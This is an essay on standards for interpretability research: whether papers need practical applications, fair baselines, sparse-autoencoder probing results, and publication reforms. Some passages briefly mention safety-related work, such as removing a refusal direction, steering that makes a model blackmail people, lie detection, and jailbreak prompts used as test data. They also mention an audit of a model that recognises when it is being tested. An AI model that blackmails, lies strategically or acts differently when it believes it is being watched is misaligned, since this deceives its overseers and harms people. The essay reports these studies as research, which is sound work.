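Orgad and colleagues call interpretability work actionable if it leads people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, and those decisions serve a purpose outside interpretability. They place work on two scales: concreteness, which is how precisely a paper describes the proposed action, and validation, which is how much evidence there is that the action helps.

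If the team that found that the bank's model forwards emails largely because of their length ends its paper by saying that the result may help banks, the suggestion is neither concrete nor validated. A proposal to delete greetings and signatures before the model reads an email would be concrete, but nobody would know whether it works until the team tried it for a month and counted the trivial emails that still reached staff.

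Work that scores low on both scales can still matter. In 2021, Geva and colleagues described some of a language model's layers as a key-value memory. They recommended no particular action, but other researchers later used the idea to edit what a model has stored without retraining it. Orgad and colleagues consider such exploratory work essential.

Their checklist for researchers has six points:

1. Name a specific problem that the work should eventually help to solve.
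2. Decide who will use the result, such as developers, practitioners or policymakers.
3. Spell out the decision or intervention that the result makes possible.
4. Where possible, carry it out and show what happens.
5. Test it in realistic settings, with large models and real data.
6. Measure success by practical standards. The result should beat ordinary techniques such as prompting and fine-tuning, hold up in other settings, leave unrelated abilities intact, and provide explanations that its audience can use.

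Requiring ordinary baselines would probably change the most papers. Orgad and colleagues object to comparing interpretability methods only with one another, which they call "grading on a curve". If researchers use an SAE to make a model refuse harmful requests more often, they should also try a well-written prompt and a small amount of fine-tuning.

Orgad and colleagues want the field to reward papers that do these things, but they do not want conferences to reject every paper that doesn't. They also think new methods and applications are compatible, since an application is evidence that a method has found something real about the model.

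### A stated goal, a task and the simplest method

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gives advice on running a project, which affects a paper long before anyone reviews it. The team advises researchers to start with a goal, which it calls a North Star, that would help the world prepare for artificial general intelligence. They should then choose a proxy task where success would convince them that they had come closer to that goal.

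One project that the team supervised shows how starting from a specific problem can lead to a new method. Sometimes every example in a fine-tuning dataset contains a misleading cue, such as a hint that the model is in training, and nobody can realistically remove it. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang set out to stop a model from learning such a cue without changing the data. After several ideas failed, they settled on removing the directions for unwanted concepts from the model's activations.

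Researchers may also start from curiosity. In that case, the team suggests exploring freely for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for a task that tests what they think they have learned. If they can't find one after a genuine effort, the team suggests moving on.

In both kinds of project, the team recommends "method minimalism", which means trying prompting, steering, probes and reading the model's chain of thought before anything more elaborate. It still considers better methods a high priority, but wants researchers to develop one only when the standard methods have failed on a worthwhile task. It also wants them to work out why those methods failed and to include those methods in the final comparison.

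The team also accepts a tested prediction about a model as a proxy task, so a paper can meet the team's standard without a practical use. For example, the claim that a single direction in a model's activations controls refusal predicts that the model will answer harmful requests once someone removes the direction. Padding a trivial email to see whether it reaches the bank's staff would count too. The team adds that the thing being explained should matter to the larger goal, and that the evidence should not consist only of interpretability concepts. If a steering vector makes a model blackmail people more often, that is better evidence than a latent with a suggestive label.

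The first transcoder paper comes fairly close to meeting this standard, since its account of how GPT-2 small completes dates could have turned out false. Google DeepMind's team would still have hesitated over the choice of model, because it expects more justification for work on tiny models and gives GPT-2 small as an example.

### What would the Rational SAE paper have to add?

The Rational SAE, the variant with a trainable activation curve, would not currently meet either standard. Yin and colleagues recommend upgrading existing SAEs, but this helps only people who already use them. Google DeepMind's team explicitly rejects lower reconstruction error as a proxy task because it sees no clear goal behind it. The Rational SAE paper's probing test doesn't help much either, since it found almost no difference between the old and new latents.

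Yin and colleagues would need to choose the application carefully. SAEs seem better at finding patterns that nobody has specified than at detecting known concepts, so they could test whether the new curve helps people find such patterns.

In a hypothetical version of the test, colleagues prepare 100 pairs of email collections. The two collections in each pair differ in one hidden way, such as whether the writer apologises before asking for something. Investigators who do not know the difference try to guess it from the five latents whose activity differs most between the collections. They do this once with the Rational SAE and once with a plain SAE given the same amount of fine-tuning. As a baseline from outside interpretability, a language model reads both collections and lists five differences.

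The researchers should decide in advance what would count as success. When each approach finds about half of the differences, a gap of 14 is roughly what it takes to rule out chance at the usual 5 per cent level. The test could then end in at least three ways:

| Hidden differences found, out of 100 | Success | Better SAE, but no practical gain | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational SAE | 65 | 65 | 50 |
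| Plain SAE, equally fine-tuned | 48 | 48 | 49 |
| Prompted language model | 45 | 80 | 45 |

In the middle column, an SAE is not worth using to compare emails, so Orgad and colleagues' baseline would count against the paper. But the result would be valuable to people who study SAEs, because it would be evidence that this improvement in reconstruction leads to more useful latents. Under a rule that recognised only practical successes, that evidence would not count.

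The test would also take much longer than making the upgrade. If every variant had to pass something similar, researchers would publish fewer of them, but the published ones would be more informative. The extra time would be harder to justify if reviewers also insisted on large models, since a student with a single graphics card could not comply. Google DeepMind's team points out that simple techniques need less computing power, but that does not help a student whose project is to improve a complicated one.

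### Token applications and easy tasks

Authors who must include an application will be tempted to add one after finishing the method. Suppose a new variant is no better than the old one, and its inventors try both on 20 tasks. If each comparison has a 5 per cent chance of producing an apparent win by luck, they have a 64 per cent chance of at least one win. They can then present that task as their motivating application without telling reviewers about the other 19.

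Researchers can also pick a task that is too easy. A fraud filter that uses a latent for gift cards might catch 98 per cent of the emails that ask for them, but a search for the words "gift card" might work just as well. Google DeepMind's team gives a more serious example, a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It could score very well on a benchmark and still miss every strategic lie. The team therefore wants researchers to keep asking how their task might differ from what they care about.

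The team says researchers may choose a proxy task afterwards to fit their insights. This is sensible for exploratory work, but it also lets them search through 20 tasks for one that works. Authors could reduce this problem by fixing the measure of success and then testing the chosen task once more on new data.

Choosing the best score after seeing the test results can mislead honest researchers too. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels recall being excited that SAEs were winning on some very noisy datasets, when they had been taking the highest test score among several methods. Suppose two classifiers both have a true AUC of 0.80, and chance moves each one's test score with a standard deviation of 0.02. The higher of the two scores then averages about 0.811. Adding an SAE to a set of methods can therefore seem to help even when it contributes nothing.

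The final paper, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, avoids this by imitating someone who has to choose a method before seeing the test data. For each dataset, the researchers picked the method that did best on validation data and then measured it on the test data. They did this once with only ordinary classifiers and once with SAE classifiers added. With plenty of balanced training data, an SAE classifier was chosen for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE classifiers slightly lowered average performance. SAEs had no advantage when training data was scarce or unbalanced either.

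### How a fairer baseline removed most of a gain

The same project shows that even an application with a baseline can mislead. Kantamneni and colleagues had mostly given their classifiers the model's activation on the last token of each text, which could put SAEs at a disadvantage if the relevant information appears earlier. They therefore also tried recording each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. If an email mentions gift cards in its opening sentence, the highest value reflects this even if the latent is inactive on the last token.

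The SAE classifiers' win rate against ordinary classifiers rose from 2.2 per cent to 19.6 per cent when the SAE classifiers used the whole text and the ordinary ones still used only the last token. The researchers then added an attention-pooled baseline, which learns how much weight to put on each token, and the SAE win rate fell to 8.7 per cent. About 63 per cent of the apparent gain had therefore come from giving only the SAE classifiers the whole text.

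A reviewer with a checklist could easily have approved the figure of 19.6 per cent, because the task was real, there were many datasets, and a classifier on the last token is a standard baseline. To catch the problem, the reviewer had to ask whether the baseline and the new method had access to the same information. A rule that requires baselines should therefore also require that they get the same data, the same parts of the text and a similar amount of tuning as the new method.

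Lamsiyah and colleagues call the episode direct evidence that how the baseline is built matters, at least in this kind of experiment. They caution against blaming every disagreement between SAE studies on how tokens are treated, because the studies also use different latents and classifiers. A matched study would keep the model, layer, data and tuning budget fixed and change one of the other choices at a time.

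Kantamneni and Engels had a similar experience when they looked for faults in datasets. In a collection of texts by people and by AI systems, they used SAE latents to find that the AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space. A classifier could use this difference without learning anything about style. The researchers first thought that only an SAE could reveal such flaws. Then Neel Nanda suggested checking which tokens in ordinary text most strongly matched the direction of a standard probe, and this also worked.

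The SAE was still considerably easier to use, thanks to existing tools such as Neuronpedia. Kantamneni and Engels also suspect that their simpler check would miss a misleading cue that ranked only second or third in relevance. They suggest that a benchmark with a short time limit might favour SAEs. If so, a rule that compares only accuracy would undervalue a tool that mainly saves people time.

### Can reviewers apply the standard?

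The closest thing to a trial of this requirement is a 2025 ICML workshop on actionable interpretability. Orgad and colleagues report that even there, 21.8 per cent of submissions had at least one reviewer who considered them not actionable enough.

The figure is weaker evidence of how common such failures are. It counts a paper even if only one reviewer objected, so it depends on how many reviewers each paper had. If each paper had three reviewers who judged it independently, objections in only about 8 per cent of reviews would produce the figure. Some of the other 78.2 per cent of papers may not have been actionable either, because a reviewer may have had the same doubt and not written it down. Authors also chose the workshop for its theme, so interpretability papers in general might do worse.

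The figure also doesn't show whether reviewers agreed. If two reviewers of the same paper usually disagreed about its usefulness, requiring a worked application would mostly add randomness to the decision. Organisers could find out by asking every reviewer to rate concreteness and validation, then comparing the ratings for each paper.

### Galileo's telescope

*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) answered Google DeepMind's team with a story about glassmaking. In 1600, the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, were grinding lenses for spectacles, which Bau considers pragmatic work of the best kind. In 1608, a Dutch spectacle-maker applied for a patent on a spyglass. Galileo built his own a year later, improved its magnification from threefold to twentyfold with lenses of Murano glass, and showed the Venetian Senate ships fifty miles away. The senators saw its military potential and doubled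 his salary. He then pointed it at the sky, where it had no military use, and found the moons of Jupiter.

Bau wants interpretability researchers to leave room for questions such as what thinking is, even when the answers have no practical use. He also wants them to detect deception and, most importantly in his view, to help people learn from AI systems.

A reader objected that Galileo was not idly curious, since he had long been working on the major scientific disputes of his time and hoped the telescope would help settle them. Bau agreed and revised the post to explain the dispute over whether the Earth orbits the Sun. The revised story supports curiosity guided by a question, which is close to what Google DeepMind's team recommends for exploratory projects, apart from the two-week limit.

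The story is also a much better defense of findings than of new methods, such as an SAE variant that nobody has applied to anything. People remember Galileo for what he saw, which others could check with their own telescopes. Bau's examples from his own field are mostly findings too, such as how models store facts or represent functions. If conferences demanded a practical use, they might reject such work, and Bau would be right to complain.

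Orgad and colleagues say they do not disagree with Bau, because they want to use actionability as a yardstick and do not expect all work to be actionable immediately. Google DeepMind's team also wants part of the field to pursue basic science, though its members disagree about how large that part should be. But the team has the impression that researchers already do too much basic science because they enjoy it, and finds it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse engineering in particular is overcrowded.

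### Do theories of change discourage deep science?

A theory of change is an account of how a piece of work will lead to some larger good. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post, who signs as Richard, argues that asking for one steers people away from important science. He says it is nearly impossible to give one in advance for the greatest breakthroughs. He asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before they had invented them, and considering only plans that would bring benefits within ten years.

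Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from less sweeping approaches. Both claims could be true, since some people may make many small improvements while others make a few great discoveries. The team concedes that basic science may produce more of the most important insights, and that following its advice may mean missing some of them.

The objection is stronger against a rule for choosing projects than against a rule for publishing results. Newton could not have said what mechanics would be good for, but he could show that it explained the orbits of the planets. A conference that accepted tested predictions would have had no reason to reject his work. But researchers choose projects with publication in mind. A student with eighteen weeks until the next deadline may avoid a deep question because she doubts she could test an answer in time.

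Some successful researchers start without a task. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful during the research. One project he supervised began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. The researchers explored for a month or two before they noticed that a single direction captured much of it. Only then did they ask practical questions, such as whether strengthening that direction makes a model harder to manipulate. Google DeepMind's team believes the project might have got nowhere if the researchers had looked for a task first.

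Even the Sonnet 4.5 result, the team's lead example of pragmatic work, began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards treating its situation as real use. The team attributes Lindsey's success partly to good taste and early access to new models, and doubts that most researchers can rely on either. His projects would still pass a rule that applied only to finished papers, because they ended with a test.

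### Would task scores crowd out understanding?

Interpretability usually takes more work than prompting. If reviewers judge both by the same score, researchers may drop work that explains a model but scores lower than prompting. The DeepMind team's opponents think that would be a serious loss. Leo Gao, the first author of OpenAI's TopK paper, argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that the field should still aim to understand networks fully, partly because a mechanistic explanation makes it much easier to work out what is going on. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) responds to both camps. It says each is partly right, and agrees with the pragmatists that research has to be grounded in models' actual behaviour.

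The worry is justified when the score measures only whether behaviour changed. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, steering was informative because the auditors tried to suppress the model's recognition of tests and then observed what it did. Lindsey warns that searching directly for whatever produced the most misbehaviour would have been a mistake. A direction found that way might simply have made the model behave badly, and the auditors would have learned nothing about how it acts when it believes a situation is real.

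But a task can also measure understanding. In another project supervised by Google DeepMind's team, Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin compared a reasoning model with the base model it was trained from. The two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. The researchers guessed that the base model could already backtrack but couldn't tell when to do it. They built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text and the reasoning model only signalled when to backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance, as their explanation predicted.

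Here the score was evidence for a claim about what training had changed, so it mattered little whether another technique for comparing models would have led to the same idea. The team itself considers comparisons with other methods crucial for a paper that recommends a method, but thinks a paper that explains a model mainly needs to show that its explanation makes correct and non-obvious predictions. Reviewers who followed this advice would not reject the study of the bank's emails just because a prompt could also change which ones reach staff.

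The team nevertheless thinks that most of interpretability's contributions to safety are about methods. In its view, future models will differ so much from today's that most discoveries about today's models are useful mainly as evidence of which techniques work. Researchers who accept this would test their methods more honestly than a reconstruction score allows, but they would still value a typical finding as evidence about a method. Such an application requirement could improve methods papers considerably without persuading anyone to write more papers about models.

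## What else could venues change?

A rule about applications would change individual papers. Conferences and journals could also change which kinds of paper they accept, what reviewers judge, and when. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team posted a negative result about SAEs online. It is a good test case for such reforms because Smith and colleagues did not consider it "a good fit" for a paper.

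### A negative result that stayed informal

The team examined whether SAEs help detect harmful requests in an unfamiliar form. It trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different datasets, which used different jailbreaks (wording that gets around a model's safety training). Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

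An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A classifier using a single SAE latent could not even fit the training data. A classifier using about 20 latents could fit it, but did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The informal format let Smith and colleagues include things that a conference paper would probably have omitted. They compared several ways of training SAEs for chat models and found little difference in the probing results, which is useful to know before training one. They also speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs, and admitted that their comparison slightly favoured the probes because they had used SAEs to find and remove misleading formatting in the datasets.

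None of this shows that reviewers would have rejected the work. Kantamneni and colleagues turned similar results into a paper, and Smith and colleagues may just have had better uses for their time. But one can ask which reforms would have given a result like this a place in a reviewed venue. Some of them are already in use:

| Reform | Problem it addresses | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
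| Accepting papers for supported claims | Reviewers mark down familiar methods | In use at a general journal that publishes interpretability |
| A category for negative results | Failed experiments stay unpublished | New at NeurIPS this year, for all of machine learning |
| A track for refutations | Criticism earns little credit | Proposed in 2025 |
| A track for replications | Repeating an experiment earns little credit | New this year at NeurIPS and at an interpretability workshop |
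| Review before results are known | Acceptance depends on success | Proposed for machine learning in 2024 |
| Broader calls for workshop papers | Authors expect only methods to be welcome | In use in interpretability since 2024 |
| Publication outside conferences | Reviewers' tastes and page limits | Long established in interpretability |

### Accepting papers for supported claims

Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR), a journal that reviews submissions all year round, does not require novelty. Under its *Acceptance Criteria*, a paper needs accurate and convincing evidence for its claims, and clearly communicated findings that would interest some of the journal's readers. A reviewer who is unsure whether anyone would be interested should assume that someone would. If the evidence falls short of a claim, the authors can run more experiments or claim less.

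This rule would help the team that found email length largely determines which emails reach the bank's staff. A reviewer could still ask for a better experiment, but could hardly reject the paper for using old techniques. Smith and colleagues' probing result would probably pass too, but a reviewer might well ask them to cut their judgement that the field had over-invested in SAEs, because one experiment cannot establish it.

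The same rule helps people who write about SAE variants. Yin and colleagues claimed only that their Rational SAE reconstructs activations better at fixed sparsity, and they had evidence for that. TMLR's criteria therefore remove a disadvantage that findings have elsewhere, but don't give them an advantage over new methods. If many venues adopted these criteria, the number of published variants could easily go up.

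Authors can exploit the rule by narrowing a claim until it is true but hardly worth reading, such as a gain in explained variance at one layer of one small model. Asking reviewers whether readers would be interested does little to prevent this, because reviewers have to resolve doubts in the author's favour. TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* do exclude papers that merely re-implement an existing idea. The journal also awards certifications such as "Featured" and "Outstanding", which take significance into account, so some of the competition for novelty may shift to those certifications.

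Interpretability researchers do publish in TMLR. For example, Sharkey and colleagues' survey of open problems appeared there in 2025. A TMLR paper can also reach a conference audience, which matters to students. NeurIPS (2026) is featuring 88 journal papers this December, 64 of them from TMLR. But nobody seems to have checked whether findings make up a larger share of interpretability papers at TMLR than at the conferences.

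### Categories for negative results

Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, called on machine learning venues to publish more negative results. They distinguish a new method that fails to beat existing ones from an established method that does worse than expected. Smith and colleagues' result is of the second kind, which Karl and colleagues think is already easier to publish. If a student's new SAE variant doesn't improve on the old one, she will probably drop it, and someone else may spend a month on the same idea.

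A dedicated track for failed methods would give researchers a reason to write them up. It would also reward failures that take no effort to produce, since anyone can invent a method that never had a chance of working. Karl and colleagues would therefore ask reviewers to consider how surprising the failure is and how well the authors explain it. Surprise is a kind of novelty, though, so this would bring back part of the preference for novelty. They also advise against giving extra credit to papers that include a section on failed attempts, because authors might add "fake failures".

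Earlier venues for negative results had mixed success. When Karl and colleagues wrote, an online journal for negative results in natural language processing and machine learning had been nearly inactive for some years, while a NeurIPS workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better!" was still running. The Negative Results type that NeurIPS introduced in 2026 is a more serious trial, because a prestigious conference may attract authors that a small journal could not.

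Smith and colleagues would have met half of the NeurIPS conditions. Many people had hoped that SAEs would be good at this task, and the team was surprised when they weren't. But NeurIPS also requires deeper analysis than a report that a result fell short of expectations. Smith and colleagues left open whether the SAE had failed to learn the concept of harmful intent or the model had no such single concept. A reviewer could fairly mark them down for not finding out which. Authors also cannot change a paper's type after submission, so they have to guess whether reviewers will also find the result surprising.

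### Refutations

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that conferences should create a "Refutations and Critiques" track. It would accept well-supported challenges to published work, including work whose experiments are reproducible but whose conclusions are misleading. Researchers whose work is criticised would take some part in the review, and the conference would link the critique to the original paper.

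Researchers currently get little reward for critiquing published work. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a researcher who discovered that a new training algorithm had looked good only because its competitor was badly tuned. He said that the research community would not value a paper about this, and he never documented it outside Twitter. Conferences do accept some critiques in their main tracks (ICLR took Wang and colleagues' study of whether interpretable SAEs steer better), but reviewers are often indifferent to the work being criticized and are occasionally connected to it.

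One weakness of the proposal is that reviewers would judge a critique partly by the influence of the paper it criticises. This would keep out petty disputes but draw critics towards famous papers. Few people would bother to refute one of many SAE variants, even if its gain was noise. Critics can also be wrong or overstate their case. Korznikov and colleagues slightly overstated theirs with their random baselines, and Schaeffer and colleagues mention a team that had to revise the claims in its refutation after finding errors in its own experiments.

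NeurIPS has no contribution type for refutations. The closest thing it has adopted is a track for replications.

### Replications

The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge began at ICLR in 2018 as an invitation to pick a paper and try to reproduce it. In 2026 it became an official NeurIPS track, its first official place in a major conference. The organisers explain in NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* that the usual standard of novelty seldom rewards such studies, and they welcome confirmations, partial replications and failed ones.

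Under NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, TMLR must accept a study first, and a committee then checks that it suits the track. The authors present it at NeurIPS, but it does not appear in the NeurIPS proceedings. Studies may only examine papers from leading conferences and journals since 2025. Someone could replicate the Matryoshka SAE paper, which ICML accepted that year. A study of *Towards Monosemanticity* or *Circuit Tracing* would not be eligible, because Anthropic published both on its own website. The track therefore excludes some of the most influential work in interpretability, which no conference has reviewed.

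BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, comes closer to meeting the field's needs. The *Call for Papers* for its October 2026 meeting includes a new track for papers of up to six pages that reproduce established interpretability results. The organisers encourage random baselines, effect sizes, and tests on further models and datasets. They are responding partly to evidence that popular methods can give plausible explanations even of untrained networks, as Adebayo and colleagues found for saliency methods in 2018. They acknowledge that such work is usually hard to publish.

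A replication track could let a team collect a second publication by repeating its own experiment. The European Conference on Information Retrieval (ECIR) guards against this in its *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, which rules out submissions from the original authors. NeurIPS's call has no such ban. Schaeffer and colleagues, by contrast, would encourage people to criticise their own papers. Both rules are sensible, because authors give something up when they report a mistake but not when they confirm a success.

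If the replication tracks grew large, careless failed replications would worry me more than self-confirmation. Suppose researchers try to replicate 100 claims, of which 60 are true, and a false claim passes by luck 5 per cent of the time. If the replications are small and a true claim passes only half the time, 68 attempts fail, and 30 of those failures (44 per cent) concern true claims. If the replications are larger and a true claim passes 90 per cent of the time, 44 attempts fail, and only 6 of those concern true claims. Reviewers who accept failures as readily as successes need to check whether the replication could have succeeded if the claim were true.

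### Review before the results are known

Karl and colleagues also suggest splitting review into two rounds. Authors would first submit a short version with the idea and experimental design but no results. Reviewers would make an initial decision on that version, then check the finished paper for soundness and quality. A student could choose a question because the answer matters, knowing that the paper would not be rejected for an unexciting answer.

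Reviewing plans before the results are known would have suited Smith and colleagues in some ways, because they started with a clear hypothesis, a measurable task and a strong baseline. But they improved the experiment along the way. When the first results disappointed them, they trained new SAEs on chat data to make the comparison fairer, and they cleaned the datasets after noticing a formatting problem. Reviewers of the original plan would have approved a worse experiment, so the rules would have to let authors make and report such changes.

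Submitting a design before running the study suits exploratory work less well. Lindsey and colleagues could have submitted a design for testing whether Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes, but only after they got the idea from an attribution graph.

Authors could also run the experiment first and submit the "plan" only if they liked the result, which would leave the published record as biased as before. This would be easy with a variant as quick to make as the Rational SAE. Pre-registration, in which researchers record their plans before an experiment, has not caught on in machine learning despite a NeurIPS workshop devoted to it. Karl and colleagues attribute this partly to how fast the field moves. No interpretability venue appears to have tried two-round review.

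### What interpretability workshops ask for

Workshops are small meetings attached to big conferences, and their organisers can change the rules quickly. The first Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, at ICML 2024, invited "rigorous negative results", software, tutorials and position pieces as less standard ways of advancing the field. For the next one, at NeurIPS 2025, the organisers added replications and critiques. The workshop's *Reminder* (2025) to authors said the organisers welcomed inconclusive work that was open about its weaknesses and would reject papers that hid significant limitations.

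Smith and colleagues' report would have fitted that call almost perfectly. The audience is also substantial. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* puts 2025 attendance at over 600.

Workshops that welcome findings and negative results probably have little effect on careers, because they don't change what a hiring committee counts. *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's announcement, describes the meeting as non-archival, so authors may present papers that a conference has already accepted or is still considering. Many will therefore bring whatever they wrote for the main conference. Comparing accepted workshop papers with conference papers would show whether the broader invitations have changed the mix of work presented.

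### Publishing without a conference

Distill, an online journal founded in 2016, published peer-reviewed interactive articles, including influential interpretability work, until it closed to new submissions in 2021. It also published criticism, including a reply to a well-known paper on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network. By Schaeffer and colleagues' count, the reply has 2 per cent as many citations as the original. Critiques may attract few citations anywhere, so the venue may not be the cause.

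Anthropic's interpretability team publishes in a similar style on its own site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, but no independent editor decides what appears there. The format clearly helps researchers publish findings. Lindsey and colleagues could describe many behaviours of Haiku at length, with the method in a separate paper, and did not need to persuade a reviewer that facts about one model were interesting enough to publish.

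The drawback is that outsiders have to take more on trust. Haiku's weights are not public, so other researchers cannot repeat the experiments on it. A conference reviewer could not have repeated them either, but might have insisted on more controls or a fuller account of the prompts where the method failed. Lindsey and colleagues chose to report how rarely their graphs were informative, but a less scrupulous team could have left that out.

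Forums such as LessWrong, where anyone can comment, offer a less formal kind of review that can work well. Demian Till's comment on Kantamneni and Engels's post was as probing as a good referee's report, and David Bau revised his essay on Galileo after a reader objected. But nobody has to comment, and an author can ignore anyone who does. Schaeffer and colleagues worry that on blogs and social media an author's following matters more than the evidence. Smith and colleagues had Google DeepMind's name to help draw attention to their work, while a student who posted the same result might have had only a handful of readers and nothing to put on a CV.

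*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* proposes a shared platform that would keep the openness of forums but add some structure. Researchers would post critiques, negative results, replications and partial results, and anyone could comment or revise at any time. The paper's motivating example is a pair of studies that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour in a model. A third study found that both were partly right but had used methods too different to compare. A shared platform might have revealed this sooner, but only if people with the right expertise had contributed. Schaeffer and colleagues report that NeurIPS received over 27,000 submissions in 2025 and that the supply of qualified reviewers has not kept pace.
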